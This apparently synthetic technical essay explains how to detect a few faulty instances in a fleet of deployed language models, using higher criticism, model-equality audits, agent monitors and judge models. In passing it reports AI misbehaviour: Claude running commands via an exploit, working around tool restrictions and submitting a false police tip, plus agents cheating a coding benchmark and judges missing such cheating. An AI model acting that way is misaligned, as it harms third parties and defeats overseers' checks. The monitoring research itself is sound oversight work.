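# Finding a few anomalous AI instances among thousands with permutation-calibrated higher criticism

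## The problem of a few faulty instances in a large fleet

Higher criticism is a statistical test for whether a small, unknown fraction of many data streams deviates slightly from the rest. It suits cases where no single stream deviates enough to stand out and the deviating streams are too few to move the overall average. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin worked out much of its theory in 2004 for cases where the statistician knows how data without anomalies behave. Stoepker, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams*, removed that requirement by shuffling the observed data many times to learn how large a value the test produces by chance.

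Companies that deploy AI models have this kind of problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs many copies of each model at once, and a fault can reach a few copies without affecting the others. Nobody seems to have published a study applying the permutation test to such a fleet, so the case for using it there has to combine general results about data streams with measurements of language models made for other reasons.

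### What counts as an instance

Here, an instance is one separately observed copy or serving route of a deployed model, and the fleet is all the instances an operator monitors together. The operator has some choice in how to define both.

The most literal kind of instance is a server replica, one of many machines (or groups of machines) that hold the same model and share the incoming requests. An instance can also be a user's route through the system. Modal, a cloud-computing company, describes in its documentation a technique called sticky routing, which sends successive requests from one client to the same replica so that it can reuse stored computations from earlier in the conversation. With sticky routing, a user's requests mostly go to one replica, so a faulty replica repeatedly affects the same users. An operator can also count API endpoints (network addresses through which other programs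 call the model) or agents (copies of the model that work through long tasks with tools such as a file editor) as instances.

These copies can share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and still behave differently. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own optimisations. Server settings differ, compilers have bugs, and two agents will have read different things an hour into their tasks. A language model also usually picks its words partly at random, which causes most of the statistical difficulty because two healthy copies will give different answers to the same question.

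### What happened to Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed public account of a partial fault in a fleet. On August 5, the routing system began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers (load balancing) made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour of August 31 the system misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

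Misrouting affected some platforms and users more than others. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was sticky, so after one request went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

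Stickiness matters a great deal for detection. In an invented example, 1,000 users send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the total, or 800 requests, are misrouted. If those 800 are spread evenly, nearly every user gets one or none, and no user stands out. If routing is perfectly sticky, eight users get only misrouted answers and the other 992 get none. The fleet-wide average is the same in both cases, but only the sticky case has a small group of odd instances to find. Anthropic's real traffic was somewhere between the two.

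Two more bugs appeared on August 25. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. A code change also exposed a dormant compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. The compiler bug was frustrating to trace because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed with irrelevant details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

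Anthropic said its evaluations were not sensitive enough to catch these problems, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and the final score on a task can still look fine. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which things had gone wrong. The bugs also made each other harder to diagnose. "Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates," Anthropic wrote, as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it isolate the bugs. It promised remedies including more sensitive evaluations and evaluations that run continuously on production systems.

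More sensitive evaluations would help, but averaging over the whole fleet would still dilute a fault confined to a few instances. If 0.8% of answers get worse by ten points on a hundred-point scale, the average falls by only 0.08 points. Detecting the fault requires keeping each instance's results separate.

### Later faults and larger fleets

Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, each affecting a different portion of traffic on a different schedule. One change introduced a bug that affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, after which Claude lost its earlier reasoning on every turn. Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and neither staff use nor evaluations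 reproduced the problems at first.

Faulty behavior can also stay hidden. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, and the website marked it as spam. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that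 the police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

Higher criticism is poorly suited to finding a false police tip, which is one glaring act in one transcript. Averaging it with a few hundred ordinary actions would hide it. The way to find such acts is to read the transcripts or have a model read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million in a second pass. The search found the four serious break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. An earlier, narrower scan had missed one of the four, which happened in January 2026 and went undetected until August. Statistical comparison of instances is for faults in which a copy keeps behaving slightly worse than it should and no single output is enough to prove it.

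The number of AI copies working on a single job has grown. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards. If such a monitor scores each action for how suspicious it looks, the operator has a long list of scores for each agent and can use them in a statistical test. However, some of the 1,000 agents will look suspicious by chance.

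### The statistical terms

The stray foreign characters of August 2025 can illustrate how to quantify luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in a hundred healthy outputs contains such a character. An engineer checks 100 outputs from one replica and finds that four contain one.

The **null hypothesis** is the assumption that nothing is wrong, which here means that this replica produces stray characters at the same 1% rate as any healthy one. The **p-value** is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For four or more stray characters in 100 outputs, it is about 0.018. If the engineer checks 1,000 healthy replicas in the same way, about 18 of them will do as badly by chance, even though a p-value of 0.018 looks like decent evidence against a single replica.

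The **level** of a test is the highest chance of a false alarm that the tester will accept. A rule that raises the alarm at four stray characters has a 1.8% chance of a false alarm for each replica, so it meets a level of 5% but not 1%. **Power** is the chance of an alarm when there is a fault. If the fault raises the rate of stray characters from 1% to 5%, the rule's power is 74%. If the rate rises only to 2%, the power is 14%.

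The **standard error** of an average is its typical distance from the true value because the sample is finite. For *t* independent scores, it equals the standard deviation of a single score (its typical distance from the mean) divided by the square root of *t*. If single scores have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 100 scores has a standard error of 1, and the average of 400 has a standard error of 0.5.

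Suppose 1,000 replicas each supply 100 normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 10. Ten replicas are faulty, and the fault raises their scores by 2.5 points, or 2.5 standard errors of a replica's average. An operator who picks out the replica with the worst average may well choose a healthy one, because the worst of the 990 healthy replicas usually lies more than 3 standard errors above the mean. The average of the whole fleet doesn't help either, since the ten faulty replicas raise it by only 0.025 points and its own standard error is about 0.032. Statisticians call such faults sparse and weak because few instances have them and each deviates too little to stand out alone. Still, somewhat more replicas have high averages than chance would produce, and higher criticism works by counting that surplus.

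Exchangeability is important when nobody knows how healthy scores behave. Observations are **exchangeable** if reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. For example, the fifth card in a well-shuffled deck is as likely to be an ace as the first, even though the cards are not independent (once four aces are out, there are no more to come). Three healthy replicas that receive prompts at random are also exchangeable, so each has the same chance of scoring worst. If one of them serves mainly customers in Thailand, the three are not exchangeable, at least when the score is a count of Thai characters.

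### The table of scores and the two hypotheses

All the data for the test fit in a table with one row for each of the *n* instances and one column for each of the *t* scores. A score is a number computed from one output, larger when the output is more suspicious. The row of scores from one instance in one monitoring window is that instance's stream. Here is a tiny invented table with *n* = 4 and *t* = 5:

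| Instance | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Instance 3's mean looks high, but none of its individual scores is unusual, since instance 1 also has a 0.9. If all four instances were healthy and exchangeable, instance 3 would still have the highest mean one time in four.

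Stoepker and colleagues write $X_{ij}$ for score *j* of instance *i* and set two hypotheses against each other:

$$H_0:\ X_{ij} \sim F_0 \ \text{ for every instance } i$$

$$H_1:\ X_{ij} \sim F_i \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad X_{ij} \sim F_0 \ \text{ for } i \notin S$$

Under $H_0$, every score in the table comes from one common distribution, $F_0$. Under $H_1$, there is a set $S$ of *s* anomalous instances whose scores tend to be larger in the sense of stochastic dominance, meaning that an anomalous instance is at least as likely as a healthy one to exceed any given threshold. We don't know which instances are in $S$, only that *s* is small compared with *n*. One of the paper's examples is a failure metric from *n* industrial machines, a few of which occasionally show higher values than they should. The same formulas apply to copies of a language model.

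The set-up assumes that the scores are independent of one another and that their distribution stays the same during the window. It also assumes that an anomalous instance is anomalous for the whole window, although according to the paper the test keeps some power if only part of a stream is affected. The test looks only for scores that rise, so an operator who worries about declining quality has to define the score so that higher means worse. The test also ignores where instances run, so it cannot exploit the pattern when a fault strikes all the replicas in one data centre, as a method that used their locations could.

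### Why compare an instance with its peers

If the operator knew $F_0$, it could calculate exactly how often a healthy instance reaches any given average, but nobody knows $F_0$ for a language model. The distribution of answer length, for example, depends on what people are asking that week, the server settings and the model version, and no formula gives it.

A single measurement of normal behavior does not stay valid for long either. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and on April 7 it reversed the change. On April 16 it released Claude Opus 4.7, a noticeably wordier model than its predecessor, with an instruction to keep answers short. It withdrew that instruction on April 20. An engineer who had measured in February how much Claude Code normally thinks and writes would have had to repeat the measurement four times in under seven weeks.

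The natural substitute is to compare each instance with the others in the same window. An update that reaches the whole fleet at once shifts all the scores together, so an instance that stood out before will generally still stand out. If most instances are healthy, most of the scores in the table reflect normal behaviour under the current model and mix of users, so no stored records are needed.

Peer comparison works only to the extent that healthy instances are exchangeable. Many companies release a new version to a few servers first, and those servers will differ from their peers without being faulty. In the Fermat experiment, one agent was the lead and 999 were helpers, so the lead's scores would probably look odd even if it behaved well. When healthy instances can differ in this way, the null hypothesis is composite, meaning that it allows many distributions instead of one. Peer comparison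 also cannot detect a fault that every instance shares, because there are no healthy instances to compare against.

### Is anything wrong, which instances, and since when

An operator with a table of scores may want to know whether anything is wrong, which instances are at fault, or when the trouble began. These are separate statistical problems. The test by Stoepker and colleagues addresses only the first, giving a yes or no answer for the whole table. They contrast it with a 2017 method by Zou and colleagues that tries to identify the anomalous streams, and with work by Kurt and colleagues (2020) on detecting a change in real time.

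An operator can sometimes detect that a fleet contains faulty instances without being able to identify them. In a healthy fleet of 1,000 instances with bell-shaped averages, one or two will typically lie more than 3 standard errors above the mean. If the operator finds eight, chance is a poor explanation, and there is good reason to halt a software rollout or look harder. But one or two of the eight are probably healthy, and the operator can't determine which from the count alone, so it needs more evidence about each server before shutting it down.

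The starting date also matters because it narrows the search to whatever engineers changed around that time. Engineers can still miss the connection. Complaints about Claude spiked on August 29, 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not at first see that the two were related.

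## Turning each instance's outputs into comparable scores

The test by Stoepker and colleagues works on a table of numbers, but language models produce text and agents produce actions, so the operator needs a rule that turns each output into a score. The test can't detect a fault that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, however much data the operator collects. For example, an operator who scores answers only by length won't detect an instance that gives wrong answers of the usual length.

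Scores also have to mean the same thing for every instance. If one instance gets requests for long essays and another gets yes-or-no questions, the difference in their word counts isn't evidence of a fault.

### Kinds of score

An obvious score for text is surprisal, which measures how unlikely an output was. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a token's surprisal is minus the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.1, and a token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of about 6.9. An operator can use one trusted copy of the model, the reference copy, to compute the surprisal of every instance's answers. Two of the August 2025 bugs would probably have raised this score, because both sometimes made Claude pick improbable tokens.

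Other faults make text less surprising. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked several companies' copies of Meta's Llama models to continue a paragraph about a book. In the printed examples, Perplexity's copy gave the same publisher and year every time, while the original weights gave varied details. A test for high surprisal would miss this. An operator worried about both directions can run the test again with the sign of the score reversed, halving the significance level of each run to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

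A harmful action may not be surprising, so to catch harm, the operator can have a second model, usually called a judge, rate how suspicious each output is. Judges can assess things that no formula captures, but they make mistakes.

A yes-or-no flag is simpler. An output scores 1 if, for example, the answer contains a stray Thai character or the code fails its tests, and 0 otherwise. An instance's mean score is then the share of its outputs that were flagged. Flags are easy to compute and explain, but they discard detail, since a program that fails one test gets the same score as one that deletes the user's files.

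Agents also leave records that are easy to count, such as tool calls and refusals, but the counts depend heavily on the task. An agent repairing a large program will call more tools than one answering a question about the weather.

### Fixed prompts and natural traffic

An operator can send the same probe prompts to every instance or score the answers that instances already give users. Fixed probes give every instance the same work, so differences between customers cannot explain differences in scores. They also raise fewer privacy concerns, because no customer wrote the prompts.

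Probes detect only the faults they trigger. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, coding tasks and general instructions exposed more altered models than requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. No short probe would have triggered the Claude Code bug of spring 2026, which affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

A dishonest company can also recognise an outside auditor's probes. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could send known benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. An operator checking its own fleet has no reason to do this, but its results could still be misleading if its probes reach the servers by a different route from customers' requests.

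Natural traffic covers the work that matters and needs no extra requests. However, an instance's outputs also depend on what its users ask, so differences between instances may come from their users. Sticky routing makes this worse because a single customer can supply much of an instance's traffic. One remedy is to score each answer against what the reference copy would be expected to write for the same prompt.

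### Comparing whole samples of text

Most of the relevant evidence on language models comes from outside auditors checking whether a company is serving the model it advertises. They usually compare one endpoint with a trusted reference. An operator would compare many instances with each other, but would face the same kinds of fault and the same choices of score.

Gao and colleagues compare two samples of text with a statistic called **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD). It needs a function $k$ that measures how similar two answers are. If $P$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ is the endpoint's, then

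$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent answers from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent answers from $Q$. The value is large when answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. For example, suppose the reference answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, while the endpoint's split is 70 to 30. Let $k$ be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.66. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08. If the two distributions were the same, it would be zero.

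Longer answers almost never match exactly, so the researchers count the positions at which two answers have the same token. To estimate how large an MMD arises by chance, they either draw more samples from the reference or repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two samples. They tested the method on models they had altered by storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) or by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, apparently because the difference hardly affects which tokens match.

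They then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 served something different from Meta's weights. The researchers accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate, which made the null hypothesis composite. They ran one test against each version and flagged an endpoint only if it failed both. Requiring both failures keeps the chance of a false alarm below the chosen level whichever version an honest company uses, but it can lower power.

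*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint, so it can use ordinary user requests. For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers from a local reference copy of the model and ranks the endpoint's answer among them by score. An answer that scores higher than 73 of the 100 has a rank of 0.73. An endpoint that serves the genuine model should produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard test (Cramér–von Mises) measures the departure from evenness. Because each answer is compared only with answers to the same prompt, ranks from hard and easy prompts are on the same scale.

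Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including log-likelihood (surprisal with the sign reversed) and entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Log-rank was the best at separating a model from its altered versions. To compute it, they rank the possible next tokens from most to least probable, find the rank of the token the endpoint returned, and average the logarithm of that rank over the answer.

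Their test was usually more powerful than MMD at detecting 4-bit versions of three models, and it reliably detected hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules. But neither method reliably detected 8-bit versions of Google's Gemma or of Mistral's model.

The methods gave very different results for one commercial endpoint. Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from the Mistral model. The MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial, because the missing space shifted all the characters out of line, while the rank test flagged it in only 19%. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test flagged it in 21%. The missing space was a real difference that an operator might want to know about, but it had nothing to do with the quality of the model. The choice of score therefore affects which kinds of differences get an instance flagged.

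Unlike these auditors, an operator controls the random seeds that its instances use to pick tokens, so it can repeat a request on the reference copy with the same seed and compare the answers token by token. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks of this kind from MMD and the rank test, which compare only distributions. Sharing the seed should remove much, but not all, of the random variation. Cai and colleagues found that commercial endpoints never exactly matched a local copy on 100 prompts, even when the model always picked the most probable token.

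### How dilution hides a fault

A faulty instance may misbehave only part of the time, like the servers that occasionally produced foreign characters. For auditors, the equivalent is a company that answers a fraction $\rho$ of requests with a cheap substitute and the rest with the genuine model. Customers then receive answers from the mixture

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\rho)\,P + \rho\,Q.$$

Under this mixture, the average score moves $\rho$ times as far as it would if every answer were replaced. MMD is a squared distance, so it is multiplied by $\rho^2$. In the yes-or-no example, it falls from 0.08 when every answer is replaced to 0.0032 when 20% are. The standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scores, so detecting a fault in one answer out of five takes about 25 times as many scores as detecting the same fault in every answer.

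Cai and colleagues measured this effect with the MMD test, mixing answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. At 20% substitution, power fell to about 5%, the level of the test, so the test gave a positive result about as often as it would have for an honest company. With smaller models, power was below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version.

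These results are discouraging for averaging subtle scores. Dilution matters less when each faulty answer has an extreme score, because the operator can count the extreme scores and ignore the rest. If one healthy answer in 1,000 passes some threshold, a few dozen passing answers among 1,000 are conspicuous.

### API-TAIL step by step

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds an audit on this idea. It is the closest published method to a higher-criticism test for language models, and it cites Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper for its search for an excess of large scores. The main difficulty is that honest companies serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is), discourage repetition to different degrees, or add standing instructions. An auditor has to allow for all of these, so the null hypothesis is composite.

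The first step is to score every answer by how surprising it is compared with what the model would normally write. At position $k$ of an answer with $L$ tokens, let $s_k(T)$ be the surprisal of the token under the claimed model at temperature $T$. Let $H_k(T)$ be the surprisal that the model would produce on average at that position, and $\sigma_k^2(T)$ its variance. The score is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(s_k(T) - H_k(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sigma_k^2(T)}}.$$

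The numerator is the excess surprisal of the whole answer, and the denominator is its standard deviation. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. A typical answer contains three of the less likely tokens and scores 0. An answer with eight of them scores about 3.04. Dividing by the standard deviation puts long and short answers, and predictable and open-ended ones, on roughly the same scale.

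The auditors next fit a single temperature to the whole batch. They try every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This absorbs any change that affects all the answers, such as a higher temperature setting. A substitute model that wrote only a tenth of the answers will barely move the fitted temperature, so its answers will still stand out.

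Next, the auditors count the answers with scores above 3. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a batch of 200 honest answers would contain about 0.27 such answers on average.

The last step is to decide what count is too high. Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the model and the type of request. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits and found the count that 95% of them did not exceed. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, so an honest company using any of these configurations has at most about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

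Allowing for so many configurations raises the thresholds, which came out between 5 and 8 for 200 answers, far above 0.27. If a company replaces 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the substitute. With a threshold of 7, the audit flags the company only if at least eight answers are extreme. Unless honest answers contribute a few, at least about 40% of the substitute's answers have to be extreme.

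The audit held up well on real services. The researchers tested 26 ordinary honest endpoints that served either Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, using both 30-token answers and answers of up to 400 tokens. The false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. Here is the power for the substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests:

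| Substitute | 30 tokens, 10% replaced | 30 tokens, 25% replaced | 400 tokens, 10% replaced | 400 tokens, 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

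The last row shows a serious failure. Qwen3.6-27B is the previous release of the claimed model, and when it ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests. At 25% substitution, about 50 of 200 answers came from the older release, yet in 93% of simulated audits no more than five answers scored above 3. An outside provider's copy of the same release was much easier to detect, so how a company serves a model can affect detection as much as which model it serves. An operator could therefore miss an instance that runs last month's version by mistake, because its answers could look ordinary when scored under the current version.

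Mei and colleagues also adapted the MMD and rank tests to the same list of legitimate configurations. Both had zero power against the study's main substitutes on short answers with 10% substitution and 200 requests. This setup put MMD at a slight disadvantage because it works best with many answers per prompt and had only two, but a separate check with ten answers per prompt also gave zero power.

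The results depend heavily on the list of configurations. Removing the settings that discourage repetition raised the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint from 0.035 to 0.269 on short answers. One endpoint that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Those failures count as false alarms only if adding instructions is a legitimate way to serve the model, which statistics can't settle.

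### From one endpoint to a fleet

API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model to detect odd answers from one endpoint, whereas a fleet test detects odd instances among many. An operator has the weights of its own model, so it could compute the same $z$ for every answer and put the values in the table of scores. It could also use scores that need no weights, such as a flag for foreign characters, because it compares the instances with each other.

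However, an operator should not copy the temperature step unchanged. Fitting a separate temperature to each instance would make every instance's scores average roughly zero, healthy or not, so a test that compares averages could not detect the faulty ones. Fitting one temperature to the whole fleet avoids this. It also keeps the healthy scores exchangeable, because reassigning answers to different instances would not change the fitted value. An instance running at the wrong temperature would then stand out, which is useful to an operator because a server that departs from the operator's own setting is faulty, whereas a company's choice of temperature is legitimate variation to an outside auditor.

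A fleet test may not need a list of legitimate configurations if all the instances are supposed to be configured alike. But if they run on different chips or software, healthy instances can differ, and much of the difficulty of accounting for legitimate configurations returns.

### Scores for agents

An agent's actions often matter more than its wording. *AgentProv* (2026) describes an audit that gives an agent fixed prompt templates and records which tool it chooses each time. The audit compares these choices with a reference agent's by MMD, counting two choices as similar only if both the template and the tool are the same. With enough samples, the audit can detect any change in how often the agent picks each tool on those templates, but it can't detect changes in what the agent then does with the tool. In a fleet, an instance's score could be 1 when it picks a tool that its peers rarely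 pick for that template.

Commercial monitoring products tend to compare an agent with its own past. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how often it selects each tool and how often it escalates a problem. For measures such as tokens used per session, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests a warning at 2 standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at 3. Boomi's *Detecting anomalies* describes a similar product that uses the last 30 days of data and evaluates each running copy independently.

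All three assume that the agent was healthy while the baseline was forming. If a copy was faulty from its first day, its faults become part of its baseline. But comparison with the past can catch a change that affects every copy at once, which comparison with peers cannot. The thresholds also need care in a large fleet, because among 1,000 healthy copies with bell-shaped measurements, about 23 will be more than 2 standard deviations above normal at any time.

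Google treats whatever an agent's designers intended as normal behaviour. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that looks for agents misusing tools, abusing privileges, abandoning their declared role, getting stuck in loops or consuming too many resources. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer applies reasoning to those sessions and returns a verdict with an explanation, and a third examines individual tool calls. The service also reports a score from 0.0 to 1.0 for its confidence that a session contains a true anomaly.

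That number could go directly into a table of scores. But if only the sessions selected by the first layer receive a score, an operator who averages those scores will not see how many sessions each instance handled without trouble. Giving every other session a score of zero would fix this.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) comes closer to comparing peers. The tool splits each agent's work into single actions and has a language model summarise each one, leaving out the details of the project. It then places the summaries on a map where similar actions lie close together. For each group of agents, it colours the regions where that group's actions are denser than the average of the other groups. A person inspects those regions and decides whether anything is wrong. Normal behaviour is whatever the other groups do, so nobody has to define misbehaviour in advance.

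The researchers used Hodoscope to find a new flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that someone has removed from a project. Several models had been looking up the missing code in the project's version history. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In another experiment, where 1.1% of the actions were cheating, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed case at about the fourth action, compared with the 91st in random order.

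Zhong and colleagues say their map is a guide for people, not a statistical test. A group can be distinctive for harmless reasons. Misbehaviour that occurs in a single run may not form a visible cluster, and misbehaviour common to all groups is harder to spot. Their experiments compared different models or different tasks, and nobody seems to have tried the tool on thousands of copies of one model.

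Still, it could help an operator design scores. Once a reviewer has seen agents copying answers from the version history, the operator can write a flag for that behavior and apply it to every instance. The test then needs fresh outputs. If the operator chose the flag because one instance looked odd in Monday's data, a test of Monday's data would be biased towards finding that instance.

### How reliable judges are

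Many of the most important scores, including any rating of how dangerous an action looks, have to come from a judge. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 examples, arranged in pairs of a bad and a harmless response to the same request. The miss rate, the share of bad responses a judge passed as harmless, ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Most of the judges were inexpensive, because the researchers focused on models costing less than $10 per million output tokens.

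Results also depended on the kind of misbehaviour and on the instructions. Judges were best at catching open violations of safety rules, especially when they had to quote evidence, but that requirement also produced many more false alarms. Judges often missed answers in which a model had bent its reasoning to agree with a user's hint. Training helped only narrowly. After Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but it then missed 86% of cases where a model had exploited a loophole in a coding task.

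A test on many outputs can tolerate a surprising amount of this. Suppose a judge raises false alarms on a fraction $f$ of harmless outputs and misses a fraction $m$ of bad ones. If an instance misbehaves in a fraction $q$ of its outputs, the judge will flag

$$f + q\,(1 - m - f)$$

of them, compared with $f$ for a healthy instance. Take a judge that misses 30% of bad outputs and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. An instance that misbehaves in one output out of ten will have a flag rate of 16%, against 10% for its peers. With 400 outputs per instance the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the instance stands out by 4 standard errors. A judge that misses 70% but has a false-alarm rate of only 2% gives flag rates of 4.8% and 2%, with a standard error of 0.7 points, which is again 4 standard errors. As a guard that has to stop individual acts, the second judge would be far worse, but for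 comparing instances the two are about equally good.

This arithmetic assumes that the judge's mistakes fall evenly across the fleet. If a judge tends to flag any computer-security work, an instance whose users are mostly security engineers will look faulty. A larger sample also won't reveal misbehaviour that the judge never flags. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was reading the version history to find the answer to its task, the model called it "a routine investigation step." It recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it the report of the exploit, which in effect told it what to look for.

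## Higher criticism when normal behaviour is known

Once every output has a score, an operator who knows how healthy instances' scores are distributed can average each instance's scores and convert the average into a p-value. Most of the theory of higher criticism (HC) assumes that the operator knows this distribution, and the assumption makes the test much easier to follow.

### Tukey's count of significant results

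The idea goes back to the statistician John Tukey, who explained it with a story in class notes at Princeton in 1976. Donoho and Jin (2004) retell the story in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. A young psychologist runs 250 hypothesis tests, finds that 11 are significant at the 5% level, and is ready to present this as an important result. A senior colleague points out that 250 tests would give 12.5 significant results on average even if there were no real effects.

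Tukey's remedy was to test the whole collection of tests, with the statistic

$$\mathrm{HC}_{0.05} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\left(\text{fraction significant at } 0.05 - 0.05\right)}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tests. This is the number of significant results minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that number. For 250 independent tests the standard deviation is 3.4, so the psychologist's score is about −0.4. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would be significant for the body of tests as a whole, which here would take 20 significant results. The name was also a label for a school of Biblical scholarship, as Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, explain.

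In a fleet, each instance supplies one test. Take the earlier example of 1,000 replicas, ten of which have averages shifted upwards by 2.5 standard errors. The 5% level turns out to be a poor choice for finding them:

| Level | Expected to pass, healthy fleet | Expected to pass, ten faulty | Average score with ten faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 57.5 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 15.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
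| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

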